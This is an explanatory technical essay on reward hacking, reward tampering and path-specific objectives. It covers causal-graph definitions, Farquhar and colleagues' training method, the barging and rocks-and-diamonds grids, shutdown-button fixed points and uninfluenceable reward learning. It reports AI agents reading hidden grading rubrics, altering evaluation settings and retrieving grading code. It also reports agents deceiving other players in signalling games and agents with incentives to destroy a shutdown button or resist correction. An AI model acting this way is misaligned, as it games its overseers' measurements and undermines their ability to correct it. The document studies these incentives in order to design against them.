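None of the three readings covers an agent that exploits a bad rule it cannot influence. In a version of the first grid without the user and the weight tiles, rocks always earn +1 and diamonds −1. The agent pushes two rocks into the goal area and receives 2 per step, while the intended reward is −2. It influences the reward only through the positions of the rocks, which is the path the designer intended, so measuring the effect along that path alone does not change its score.

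This is still reward hacking by the definition of Skalse and colleagues, which compares two reward functions regardless of the path the agent's influence takes. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues leave this case out on purpose. They note that an agent with no incentive to tamper still needs a well-specified reward function.

Input tampering is close to the boundary between gaming and tampering. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues classify it as a variety of gaming, because the rule is intact and only its input is false. Suppose an agent paints a rock to look like a diamond. If the causal model treats paint as part of the work, the agent has exploited a rule that gives painted rocks the same reward as diamonds. If it treats paint as part of the observation settings, the agent has pushed those settings out of their intended range. The classification therefore depends on how the modeller chooses to represent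 paint.

### Reading the grading code

An agent may also open the grading code and leave it unchanged. Reading the code affects what the agent knows, and through this its later actions:

- action → knowledge of the rule → later action → work → reward

By the definition above, reading the code is not tampering with the scoring rule, even if the designer assumed the agent would never do it, because tampering requires influencing the rule. In the analysis of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, it counts as seeking information. When every path from a variable to the reward passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only instrumental reason to influence that variable is to make it more informative about something else.

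Reading an answer key could still lead to input tampering, depending on what the score is supposed to measure. If the user only wants a correct answer, a copied one is enough. If the score is supposed to show that the agent can solve the problem by itself, copying breaks the relationship between the answer and the agent's ability. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues loosely define such a relationship by what would happen to the input (here, the answer) if someone changed the feature (here, the agent's ability). An agent with the key would submit the correct answer even if someone took away that ability.

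*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, counts this kind of reading as cheating. In one task, the agent draws a picture for a competition and cheats if it opens the hidden scoring rubric. Claude Fable 5.1 opened it in 90% of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in none. Across all ten task categories, which also include other kinds of cheating, the cheating rates of nine agents ranged from 11% to 78%.

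For Phan and colleagues, what counts as cheating depends on the expectations a task sets up. Looking up an existing proof is fine if a user wants a theorem proved, but it is cheating in an interview that tests the agent's own ability, even if the available files and the causal path from the file to the answer are the same. A designer could still apply the path criterion by adding a node for the agent's knowledge of the proof and cutting the path through it only in interviews. But the reason for the cut would be the expectation of independent work, which is not a causal fact in the diagram.

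Agents sometimes both read and alter the system that scores them. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had changed evaluation settings and retrieved grading code. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that an attack by OpenAI agents that month seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answer keys. An agent can use such knowledge to fool or change the scorer, or to tailor its work to a scorer it leaves unchanged. Cutting the path through the scoring rule removes only the first of these reasons for reading the code.

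## Training an agent on a path-specific objective

An agent can be trained on a path-specific effect instead of the return. Farquhar and colleagues worked this out for agents that act over many steps. Their concern extended beyond the reward process to any part of the world that is hard to write a reward for and that deliberate influence could easily harm.

### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues call such a part of the world delicate state. It is subtle, meaning that designers struggle to specify a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that an agent that sets out to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example. Everything else is robust state, such as the bandwidth a company's recommendations use. The company may know exactly what that bandwidth costs but have no idea how to value a change in its users' opinions.

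A state can be subtle for any of five reasons:

- Not ordered: there may be no defensible ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to write one down. Users' beliefs and preferences are the obvious case.
- Vague: a ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it correctly.
- Unenforceable: the designers can specify the right reward but can't make sure the agent receives it. If the state is the reward function itself, a modified version might no longer punish the agent for the modification.
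- Illegal: the law may forbid the reward. An agent that earns a reward for moving the market price of an asset may be committing market manipulation.
- Structural: the designers may choose not to reward the state because of its role in a larger system. One agent's performance measure may be an input to another agent, for example. Judges work under a similar restriction when they have to apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

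Reward tampering falls under the third reason. The designer of the rocks-and-diamonds grid can say exactly which weights are right, but a penalty for changing them would be part of the same rule that the agent can change.

An agent can have an incentive to control the delicate state even when its reward function leaves that state out. The recommender system, for example, is rewarded only for clicks but still gains by shifting opinions. The usual remedy is a better reward function. Farquhar and colleagues instead try to remove the incentive, so that nobody has to specify which values of the delicate state would be good. This makes the agent safe only if the delicate state is also stable, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to harm it.

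### The objective and Proposition 1

The formal setting is a Markov decision process whose state has two parts, a robust part S and a delicate part Z. At each step the agent observes both and takes an action A. The next S and the next Z can each depend on the current S, Z and A, and the reward can depend on all of them. In research on reward tampering, Z is usually the scoring rule, and researchers often assume that the rule does not directly affect the work being scored.

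The path-specific objective for an action a depends on three choices:

- a set of edges to keep, G′
- a policy π that picks the agent's later actions
- a default action ā to compare with a

The score of a is its effect on total return along the kept edges, by Pearl's definition. The score uses the policy π because an action's value depends on what the agent does next. Fixing the later actions also leaves only one open decision, as the theorem on control incentives requires. Farquhar and colleagues set π to the policy that the agent currently expects its future self to follow.

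To protect the delicate state, the designer cuts two kinds of edge from the present step onwards, those from actions to Z and those from S to Z. Proposition 1 in the paper gives the resulting score. Write 𝒰 for total return and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ for the values that all the later delicate variables would have had under the default action. Then

$$\text{score}(a) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,a,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}} - \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\bar a}.$$

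The first term is a nested counterfactual. It is the return if the agent takes action a now and follows π afterwards, while the delicate variables behave as if the agent had taken ā. The second term is the ordinary return under the default. It is the same for every candidate action, so training can ignore it.

A small invented example shows why both kinds of edge must be removed. An agent writes two reports for the same reader, and its reward for each is the report's quality times the reader's leniency. The second report reuses the first one's material, so its quality is the same. By default, quality and leniency are both 1, and the return is 1 + 1 = 2. A careful first report has quality 1.4, for a return of 1.4 + 1.4 = 2.8. A flashy first report has quality 1 but charms the reader, whose leniency doubles before the second report, for a return of 1 + 2 = 3. An ordinary agent therefore writes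 the flashy report.

Leniency is the delicate variable here. Cutting only the edge from action to leniency has no effect, because the action influences leniency through the first report (action → first report → leniency → second reward). The flashy report still scores 3. If we also cut the edge from report to leniency, the second reward uses the default leniency of 1. The flashy report then scores 2 and the careful one 2.8, or 0 and 0.8 after subtracting the default return.

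Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal also computed an objective from the values that part of the world would take under some natural decision. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Taylor's proposal mostly covered one-step decisions and had no robust state. Their version adds the interaction between the two kinds of state over time, which creates indirect routes like the one through the flashy report.

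### Why no incentive over the delicate variables remains

The proof of Proposition 1 is short. Once the designer has cut the edges into Z from actions and from S, the only edges into a delicate variable come from earlier delicate variables, so no directed path leads from the present action to any later value of Z. In Pearl's modified model, every delicate variable therefore takes its default value, and the model computes everything else as usual from the action the agent is considering. This gives the formula for the score.

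An agent that is optimal for this score in the real environment is also optimal for ordinary return in the modified model, so it has the incentives that the cut graph admits. By the graphical criterion of Everitt and colleagues, it has no control incentive on Z, because no directed path from the decision runs through Z in that graph. Influencing Z would still produce a gain in the real environment, but the objective doesn't count it.

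The edges out of Z are still in place, so the agent can observe the reader's mood or the current scoring rule and adapt its work to it. Ward and colleagues contrast path-specific objectives with impact measures, which penalise an agent for moving a variable away from where it would otherwise have been. Such a penalty gives a recommender system a reason to stop its users from developing new interests, which would count as a deviation, whereas a path-specific objective does not.

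*Agent Incentives* had already proposed a similar fix for recommender systems: rewarding the system for the clicks that a fixed model of the user predicts instead of for actual clicks. *Discovering Agents* (2022) points out that the safety of this design depends on how the designers obtained the user model. Reading incentives off a graph is reliable only if the functions for the non-decision variables do not respond to other functions in the system. The same condition applies to a path-specific objective. If the designers keep refitting their simulator to users whom the agent has already influenced, that influence affects the agent's score through a path that the graph does not show.

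### The training procedure

The definition leads to the following procedure.

1. Split the state. The designer decides which variables are delicate and builds a simulator of how the delicate and robust parts evolve.
2. Fix a policy π for the agent's later steps, so that only the present action is open, and choose the default behaviour.
3. Simulate the default. Starting from the present state, run the simulator under the default behaviour and record the delicate variables at every later step.
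4. Substitute. Go back to the same starting state, with the same noise terms, and run the simulator with the candidate action followed by π. Wherever a function needs a delicate variable, including π itself, give it the recorded value. The robust variables evolve freely.
5. Add up the rewards from this second run. The total is the candidate's score.
6. Update the policy towards actions with higher scores, then repeat from other states, with the improved policy as the new π.

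The substitution happens only in the simulator, so the agent's next real decision starts from whatever state its last action actually produced.

The designer needs to know more than the agent does. If part of the delicate state is hidden from the agent, the designer can still compute the score by observing or simulating that part. This may be easy for a scoring program, but Farquhar and colleagues consider it hard for psychological states such as beliefs. In their larger experiment, which simulates a content recommender, the extra computation added less than 15% to the training time.

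The values recorded in step 3 must not depend on the action being scored, or on anything that action affects. Otherwise the action could still influence the reward through the path that the designer meant to cut. In the extreme case, where the simulator recomputes the delicate variables under the action being scored, the score is just the ordinary return.

These values also should not depend on the policy being trained because, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, the standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning would no longer apply. Those proofs assume a fixed problem, but here every policy update would change the problem for the next update. The formal definition would create this dependence because it allows π to choose the later actions in the default run too. In practice, Farquhar and colleagues prefer to take the default behaviour from a separate policy that the designer trusts.

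### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method in a very small environment, in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is standing beside a river on the shorter of two routes. The person's position is the delicate state. At each step the agent can take the long route, try the short route, or push the person into the river.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
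|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Reward 0, person ends up in the river | Nothing happens |

To judge the results, they also calculate an "oracle" return, which subtracts 11 points for barging. It represents what the designer really wants, and no agent trains on it. They compare an ordinary agent, an agent that optimises the path-specific objective, and a version of the second agent that takes a random action 10% of the time.

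| Agent | Behaviour | Return | Path-specific return | Oracle return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | – | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% random actions | Adapts to where the person is | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The standard agent earns 0 for barging and 10 for the short way. The oracle return subtracts 11, which leaves −1.

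The path-specific agent scores its actions as if the person stays where they are at the time of the decision, on the path. The short way never earns reward under this scoring, because the person is still counted as being in the way even after the agent barges them. That leaves the long way as the only source of reward. The agent takes it and gets a return of 1, a tenth of the standard agent's. Its oracle return is also 1, because it barges nobody. Farquhar and colleagues regard the lower return as intended, because they assume the reward function leaves out some of what the designer cares about.

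The third agent has the same objective but sometimes slips. If a slip is equally likely to be either of the two actions it did not choose, about one episode in twenty begins with an accidental barge. The person is then in the river when the agent makes its next decision, and it deliberately takes the short way for 10. That is 9 more than the usual reward of 1, which raises the average return to about 1 + 0.05 × 9 = 1.45, close to the reported 1.43. On the oracle return, the same episode gains 9 and loses 11, so the average is about 1 − 0.05 × 2 = 0.9. An inflexible agent that always went the long way would lose the 11 without gaining the 9, for an oracle return of about 0.45. The path-specific return stays at 1 because, with the person held on the path, a slip only wastes a step before the agent takes the long way.

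How good these results look depends on the size of the penalty. Barging and then taking the short way is worse than the long way only if the penalty exceeds 9 points. With a penalty of 5, the standard agent would have an oracle return of 5 and the path-specific agent would still have 1. The method rules out barging as a means to the ice cream, regardless of how the harm to the person compares with the value of the ice cream. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that in an environment this simple, the designer could just put the penalty in the reward function. They intend the method for cases where nobody can write that penalty down.

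Barging itself also carries no penalty. Under the substitution, barging first and then taking the long way earns 0 + 1, the same total as taking the long way at once. With a discount factor of 0.99, barging first earns only 0.99, so the agent avoids it, but only because it wastes a step. Without discounting, the two plans tie, and if the agent broke the tie by barging, its next decision would start with the person in the river and the short way open.

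The same environment shows what can go wrong if the substituted values come from the policy under training. Suppose the current policy is to barge and then take the short way. In a default run under this policy, the person is on the path at step one and in the river at step two. The score therefore uses the river position at step two, whatever the agent does at step one. Barging and then taking the short way scores 10 before discounting, and the long way scores 1. Trying the blocked short way twice also scores 10, because the second attempt is scored with the person in the river. The agent has no control incentive on the person's position, because its present action cannot change the substituted value. But barging is still one of its optimal actions, and training may never move away from it. If the substituted values instead come from a fixed default in which the person stays on the path,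 barging and then taking the short way no longer scores 10.

### Treatment rules, advertisements and signalling games

Medical statisticians were optimising decisions along selected paths before Farquhar and colleagues proposed the method for safety. In *Estimation of Personalized Effects Associated With Causal Pathways*, Nabi, Kanki and Shpitser (2018) used records of more than 50,000 HIV patients in Nigeria to look for rules for assigning drugs. A drug can fail because it is chemically weak, or because its side effects lead patients to stop taking it. The researchers wanted rules that maximise the chemical effect, so they set toxicity and adherence to the values expected under a reference treatment. The outcome was the logarithm of each patient's CD4 count, a measure of immune function, after one year and two treatment decisions.

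A version of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, adapted to path-specific effects gave an expected outcome of 7.34 (95% interval 6.10 to 7.55) under the path-specific rules and 6.89 (5.82 to 7.12) under rules that maximise the total effect. The two intervals overlap widely. The average outcome in the data was 5.64. In an analysis of the first decision alone, one of the two estimation methods gave a higher estimate for the total-effect rule than for the path-specific rule, 5.79 against 5.62.

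Ignoring part of a drug's effect can raise the expected outcome because, Nabi and colleagues suggest, the chemically stronger drugs are sometimes harder to take. The figure of 7.34 is for patients who receive the strong drugs but tolerate and take them as they would the reference treatment. Real patients would have the strong drugs' side effects. In general, a path-specific score is a forecast of the outcome in the modified model, and the real outcome of the chosen action can be better or worse.

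A study of online advertising shows how cutting a path can change which action wins. Shrivastava, Kawakami and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Confidence Best-Arm Identification for Causal Mediation Analysis*, choose among actions by the first term of the natural direct effect, which is the one-step case of the formula in Proposition 1. Their data came from about 3.16 million ad impressions, from which they took ten advertisements. The mediator was how visible the ad's slot on the page was, in three levels. For each ad x, the score combines its own click rate in each kind of slot z with the slots that a default ad x₀ would have received:

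$$\text{score}(x) = \sum_z P(\text{click} \mid z,\ do(x)) \; P(z \mid do(x_0))$$

The ad with the highest overall click rate appeared in the top slot 23.7% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the ad with the highest path-specific score. Part of the first ad's advantage came from its position on the page, and it lost the lead once the score gave every ad the same mix of slots. The sampling algorithm needed a median of 12,928 impressions to identify the winner, against 21,248 when it sampled all the ads equally, and it picked the right ad in all 100 runs. The task is a single choice with no later steps, and the result assumes that no hidden factor affects both slot visibility and clicks. *Semi- and non-parametric approaches to individualized treatment regimes* (Dolmatov, Moodie and colleagues, 2026) extends the medical version with rules for treatments that have several mediators, one of which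 stays at its reference value. Its methods can also subtract a known cost, such as the expense of treating side effects.

None of these studies involves an agent that might deceive or manipulate anyone, but Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, trained small agents in two signalling games where deception is advantageous. They used the definition of deception from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, by Ward, Everitt and two co-authors. Under this definition, one agent deceives another if it intentionally causes the other's decision and the other has a false belief that the first does not share.

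In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. The signaller defends or retreats. A second player sees this choice and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The second player follows a fixed policy of attacking only when the signaller retreats.

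Without any safeguard, the signaller learns to always defend, which deceives the other player whenever the signaller is weak. With these payoffs, it averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9 points. To train it on a path-specific objective, Sahbane and colleagues removed the edge from the signaller's move to the other player's decision and drew that decision from a fixed distribution instead. The signaller could then gain only from the move itself, so it learned to defend when strong and retreat when weak. When it plays this way against the real opponent, it averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8 points, only 0.1 fewer than when it always defends.

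In the second game, the signaller sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a message, and the other player bets on the number. Usually the signaller earns most when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by causing a particular wrong bet. Because it earns points only through the bet, cutting the edge from message to bet makes all messages score the same, and the agent learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues also tested shielding, a method that checks each new policy for deception and accepts it only if it passes. The shielded agent learned to report the number truthfully. Both games have one step and are easy to solve by hand, so they provide little evidence about larger systems, but the second one shows a drawback of path-specific objectives. Teaching, warning and informing people all work by changing what they believe, and an agent whose objective ignores every path through people's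 beliefs has no reason to do any of them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) likewise places path-specific objectives among the approaches that aim to remove all incentives to influence people, and notes that some changes in what people want may be legitimate.

Little training of this kind seems to have been done beyond these games. In 2023, Ward and colleagues still left an extension to multiple time steps and practical tests against manipulation to future work. They added that measuring any improvement may first require a better understanding of human agency. The 2026 work described above concerns one-off choices by advertisers and doctors, and no large language model appears to have been trained on a simulated path-specific effect. Research on language models still analyses control incentives but does not simulate these effects. For example, *MONA* (2025)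 trains an agent without any reward from later steps and relies on an overseer's approval to provide foresight. *MONA* proves that such an agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards, although the agent still has one on the approval it receives for the present step.

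## Choosing the values that replace cut paths

A cut path still needs a value, called the baseline, and the choice of baseline affects what the agent does. In the barging example, the agent takes the long way if the baseline keeps the person on the path, but it may still barge if its own policy determines where the person stands.

### Four kinds of baseline

Suppose the agent decides at time t, when the robust state is s_t and the delicate state is z_t. To score an action, the designer needs a value z̄ for the delicate state n steps later. Farquhar and colleagues suggest taking it from a trusted policy π̄, from a rule p̂ for how the delicate state drifts by itself, or from the present value. The agent's own policy π is a fourth option.

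| Baseline | Substituted value | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | $\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$ | A trusted policy and a simulator of the whole system |
| State | $\bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n} \mid z_t, s_t)$ | Knowledge of how the delicate state usually changes |
| Fixed | $\bar z = z_t$ | A record of the delicate state, which should change little |
| Own policy | $\bar z \sim p_{\pi}(Z_{t+n} \mid s_t, z_t)$, from a separate run | A simulator and the agent's current policy |

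Here p_π̄ is the distribution of the delicate state after n steps of following π̄. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat their other two suggestions as shortcuts for when the designer cannot simulate the whole system. The own-policy baseline needs a separate run so that the value doesn't depend on the candidate action. They place decoupled approval, which gives feedback on a different action from the one the agent takes, in this category.

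The choice of replacement values can change which action the agent prefers. In the earlier example, the agent earns quality times leniency for each of two reports. Suppose it can put its effort into the first report, for qualities of 1.4 and 1, or into the second, for qualities of 1 and 1.5. With leniency fixed at its present value of 1, the totals are 2.4 and 2.5, so the agent favours the second report. If the designer knows that readers tire and instead uses a state baseline in which leniency falls to 0.5 by the second report, the totals are 1.9 and 1.75, so the agent favours the first.

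In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated content recommender, the choice of replacement values made little difference. The policy baseline recommended topics at random, the state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step, and the fixed baseline kept users' initial preferences. All three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline slowed it slightly more. The simulation is a weak test of the choice because preferences move only slightly at each step. The differences are much larger when the delicate state can change abruptly, as a scoring rule can.

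### An agent that supplies its own baseline

*Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the 2016 post by Taylor and Olah, takes the baseline from the agent's own behaviour. It uses two copies of the agent's action. One copy, A, determines the variable B whose influence the agent should ignore. The other copy, A′, determines the rest of the outcome C. If A comes from a distribution d and A′ from a distribution d′, the expected utility is

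$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\big[U(C)\big], \quad A \sim d,\; A' \sim d',\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'), do(B)).$$

A distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher against it:

$$d \in \arg\max_{d'} v_d(d').$$

This makes the solution a fixed point. The agent's behaviour d determines how B behaves, and d must also be the best response to B's behaviour. The agent can't just pick the highest-scoring action, because changing its behaviour changes B and therefore the scores. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which game theorists use to prove that equilibria exist, guarantees at least one solution as long as the agent can randomise.

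The post's main example shows why randomising may be necessary. An agent makes paperclips, and people press its shutdown button if it makes ten. Its utility is the number of paperclips if nobody presses the button, and rewards shutting down if somebody does.

| Action | Is the button really pressed? | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 |
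| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

No single action is a solution. If the agent always shuts down at once, the button stays unpressed, and the agent would do better to make ten paperclips. If it always makes ten paperclips, someone presses the button, and the agent would do better to shut down at once. When the button is pressed, shutting down is better for the agent than pressing the button itself, and when the button is unpressed, making ten paperclips is better than destroying it.

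Suppose instead that the agent makes ten paperclips with probability q and otherwise shuts down at once. The button is then pressed with probability q. Given this probability, shutting down scores 10q and making paperclips scores 10(1 − q). These scores are equal at q = 1/2, where each is 5. Pressing the button scores 2.5 and destroying it scores 4.5, so this mixture is the only solution. The agent has no reason to interfere with the button, which is what the objective was meant to achieve.

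The agent never actually gets the score of 5, however. It either shuts down with the button unpressed or makes paperclips with the button pressed, and both give a utility of 0. An ordinary agent would destroy the button and get 9. The lower utility may be acceptable if it means the agent leaves the button alone, but the loss has no upper limit. *Games for factoring out variables* shows that the solutions are the symmetric Nash equilibria of a two-player game, in which one player's action sets B and the other's sets everything else. The two players are really the same agent, so they always make the same move. The post constructs a game in which the agent chooses between two actions that look good only if the players choose differently. Since they can't, each action yields −W, where W can be arbitrarily large, while a third action that the agent never takes yields −1.

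There can also be several fixed points. The barging example has at least two: always taking the long way, and barging before taking the short way. *games for factoring out variables* suggests choosing the fixed point with the highest score. That rule would select barging, which scores 10, while the long way scores 1.

### Fixed forecasts, lotteries and coin flips

*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* proposes a simpler objective, in which a fixed distribution over actions determines B and the agent optimises only the other copy. This removes the circularity and the need to randomise. But the fixed distribution may describe the agent's real behaviour poorly. If it consists of random actions, for example, people would probably never press the button. An agent that relies on this forecast would be so confident that the button is unpressed that it would not look at it.

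One suggested repair is to update the forecast after every real action and observation. The agent would then pay attention to the button once it had done something that might make people press it. As noted in the discussion below the post, such an agent may want to undo the repair by turning itself into an agent that keeps the present forecast forever. This is because at each step it treats the button as independent of what it does next.

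A later comment describes a way to exploit the simpler objective. The agent buys a lottery ticket and arranges for the button to be pressed unless the ticket wins. The fixed forecast still gives, say, a 90% chance that the button stays unpressed. The ticket has won in every case where the button is unpressed, so the plan appears to win 90% of the time. This works because the formula conditions on the button's state, which selects the cases where the ticket won. Taylor and Olah's objective instead sets the button's state by an intervention, which doesn't change the odds of winning the lottery.

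A different objection is that Taylor and Olah's objective ignores the agent's evidence about whether the button will be pressed. For example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards the button is pressed if the coin landed heads, whatever the agent made. A paperclip is worth 2 if the button is pressed, a staple is worth 1 if it is not, and anything else is worth 0. The best policy is to make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails, which earns 1.5 on average. But the objective samples the button's state independently of the coin, so a paperclip always scores 1 and a staple 0.5. The agent therefore makes paperclips every time and earns only 1 on average.

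Learning about the button is different from influencing it. The reply that the agent is behaving as intended, because the coin matters only through the button and the agent is supposed to ignore the button's influence, is right about the formula but overlooks this difference. An agent that sees its operators preparing to shut it down should be able to finish its work safely without trying to change their decision. Pearl's definition permits this in the coin example. The default run uses the same noise terms as the real one, so the button is pressed on heads in both, and the agent can respond to the coin without gaining any control over the button.

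### Freezing the current scoring rule

For reward tampering, a fixed baseline means that the agent evaluates future states with the scoring rule in force now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. They trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on Gödel machines, programs that can change any part of their own code. With θ_t for the rule at time t and m for the end of the episode, an ordinary agent at time k maximises the sum on the left below, and a current-reward-function agent maximises the sum on the right:

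$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\ \theta_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\ \theta_k)$$

The agent cannot influence θ_k, which is already settled when it acts. The next rule may still affect its choice, because that rule will guide its later actions. An agent whose aims change this way can undo its own work, for example by pushing rocks into the goal area and later pushing them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to handle this problem.

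The agent can plan around the change. On the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the weights initially favour rocks. If the agent visits the user, it will later collect diamonds, which the present rule scores as a loss. It therefore avoids both the user and the weight tiles, keeps the wrong rule, and gathers rocks. Its incentive runs along a path that the frozen rule does not cut:

- action → next rule → later action → work → reward under the present rule

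The agent can instead ignore the change and choose each action as if it would follow the present rule for the rest of the episode. This also cuts the link from the next rule to later actions in the agent's calculation. Farquhar and colleagues' training procedure does the same when it gives recorded delicate values to both the policy and the reward. On the grid, such an agent neither avoids the user nor seeks the weight tiles. It passes the user, gets the corrected rule, and gathers diamonds.

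This success depends partly on the layout. A wall stands on one side of the agent, and the user's tile lies on the direct route to the rocks. The agent reaches the user because it has no reason to make a detour, not because it seeks the correction. If the user stood in a far corner, an agent that ignored future changes would gather rocks without ever receiving the correction.

The results rest on up to three assumptions about the scoring rule:

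- Private: the rule affects the world only through the agent's actions.
- Uninformative: the rule contains no information about how the world will respond to actions.
- State-based: the rule evaluates the state of the world and not the future rule itself.

Under all three assumptions, Everitt and colleagues show that the only instrumental goal an agent that plans around changes can have for the rule is to preserve it. An agent that ignores changes has no instrumental goal to influence the rule, and this result requires only the private and state-based assumptions. Each assumption can fail in practice. If other agents can inspect the rule, an agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a changed rule would reveal something useful about the world, an agent that plans around changes may alter the rule to see the reaction.

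The better design depends on the threat. Planning around changes protects a good rule from accidents, while ignoring them lets the user correct a bad one. A designer may make this choice without noticing, by choosing a learning algorithm. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that some versions of SARSA, which evaluates the actions the agent actually takes later, tend to plan around changes. Q-learning, which assumes the best available action at every later step, may tend to ignore them.

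### The rule a safe policy would have produced

A policy baseline can take account of corrections that have not happened yet. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in the envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that someone would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope, because it learns nothing from its own message about what the other message would have been.

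They call a process for learning a reward function uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. If h is the full history of the agent's actions and observations, and μ is a possible environment, the process must have the form

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h).$$

The agent's actions can change how much it learns about μ, but they have no effect on which reward function goes with which μ.

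A weaker property, unriggability, requires only that no policy changes the expected reward function. This isn't enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a coin flip determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent earns a reward if its side wins. The agent can swap the two reward functions before the flip. Each is still equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will make the swap, because it then earns the reward for losing, which is much easier than winning.

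Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They choose a default policy, here called π_safe, and give each environment the reward functions that the process would have produced under that policy:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_{\text{safe}}, \mu)\, P(R \mid h)$$

They tested this on a small grid where an agent asks a parent which career to follow. Money is worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step costs 0.1. The standard agent treats each career as equally likely to be the right one until it asks a parent, then adopts the first answer it gets. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give, because its default policy is to walk to her.

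| What the parents would say | Standard agent | Its true return | Counterfactual agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

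When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent can predict this and avoids asking, because an official answer would replace its 50% chance of being a banker with a much less profitable career. When the mother would say "banker", the standard agent makes a pointless trip to ask her, which the counterfactual agent skips. The comparison favours the counterfactual agent by construction, since Armstrong and colleagues define the mother's answer as the correct one. The experiment shows how the standard agent manipulates its own learning, but not that the mother was the right person to ask.

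The default policy doesn't have to be good at the task. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later earns rewards for selling drinks to people who wear them. To sell more drinks, it gives everyone a wristband. The designers can instead base the drinks reward on whether a customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. Checking every ID is a poor policy because each check carries a penalty, and its expected return is −1. But it reliably separates adults from teenagers, so the robot trained on this counterfactual gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults.

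Everitt and colleagues apply the same construction to the scoring rule. A counterfactual agent maximises

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t;\ \tilde\theta_t),$$

where S_t is the state its real actions produce and θ̃_t is the rule that would have been in force at time t if it had followed π_safe from the start. To evaluate a plan, it predicts what will happen, uses the user's real corrections to infer what the user intends, and then works out how that user would have updated the rule under π_safe. This requires the user's corrections to follow the same stable causal mechanism in both cases, and the agent must be able to learn that mechanism.

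Under the three assumptions above, the agent's only instrumental goal for the real rule is to make it more informative about the counterfactual one. This is a weaker guarantee than having no instrumental goal. An agent that wants information may ask the user sensible questions, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it may also interrogate the user by force.

Direct learning is a form of uninfluenceable learning without a default policy. The agent treats the intended rule as an unknown fact and everything the user says as evidence about it. On the grid, the agent goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user is trustworthy. The agent never observes the intended rule, so it cannot learn from data how the evidence relates to the rule. The designer has to specify this relationship, and a mistake in it could lead the agent to dismiss a valid correction.

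### Rocks and diamonds under a do-nothing baseline

Doing nothing is a common default policy. In the grid, only the agent's movements trigger changes to the weights, so standing still would leave the initial, wrong weights in place. A counterfactual agent with this baseline therefore gathers rocks and keeps the diamond out of the goal area. Crossing the user's tile doesn't change this behavior, because the correction triggered there never happens in the baseline run.

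| How the agent chooses the rule for evaluating its plans | Rule it follows | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
| Present rule, planning around changes | The initial, wrong rule | Rocks |
| Present rule, ignoring changes | The corrected rule, after it passes the user | Diamonds |
| Rule that would result from going to the user and staying there | The correct rule from the start | Diamonds |
| Rule that would result from standing still from the start | The initial, wrong rule | Rocks |

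Of the two agents that gather rocks, only the one that plans around changes has a reason to avoid the user. The do-nothing agent has no reason to avoid the user or change the weights, so it passes the test for an incentive to tamper, even though it does the wrong task throughout.

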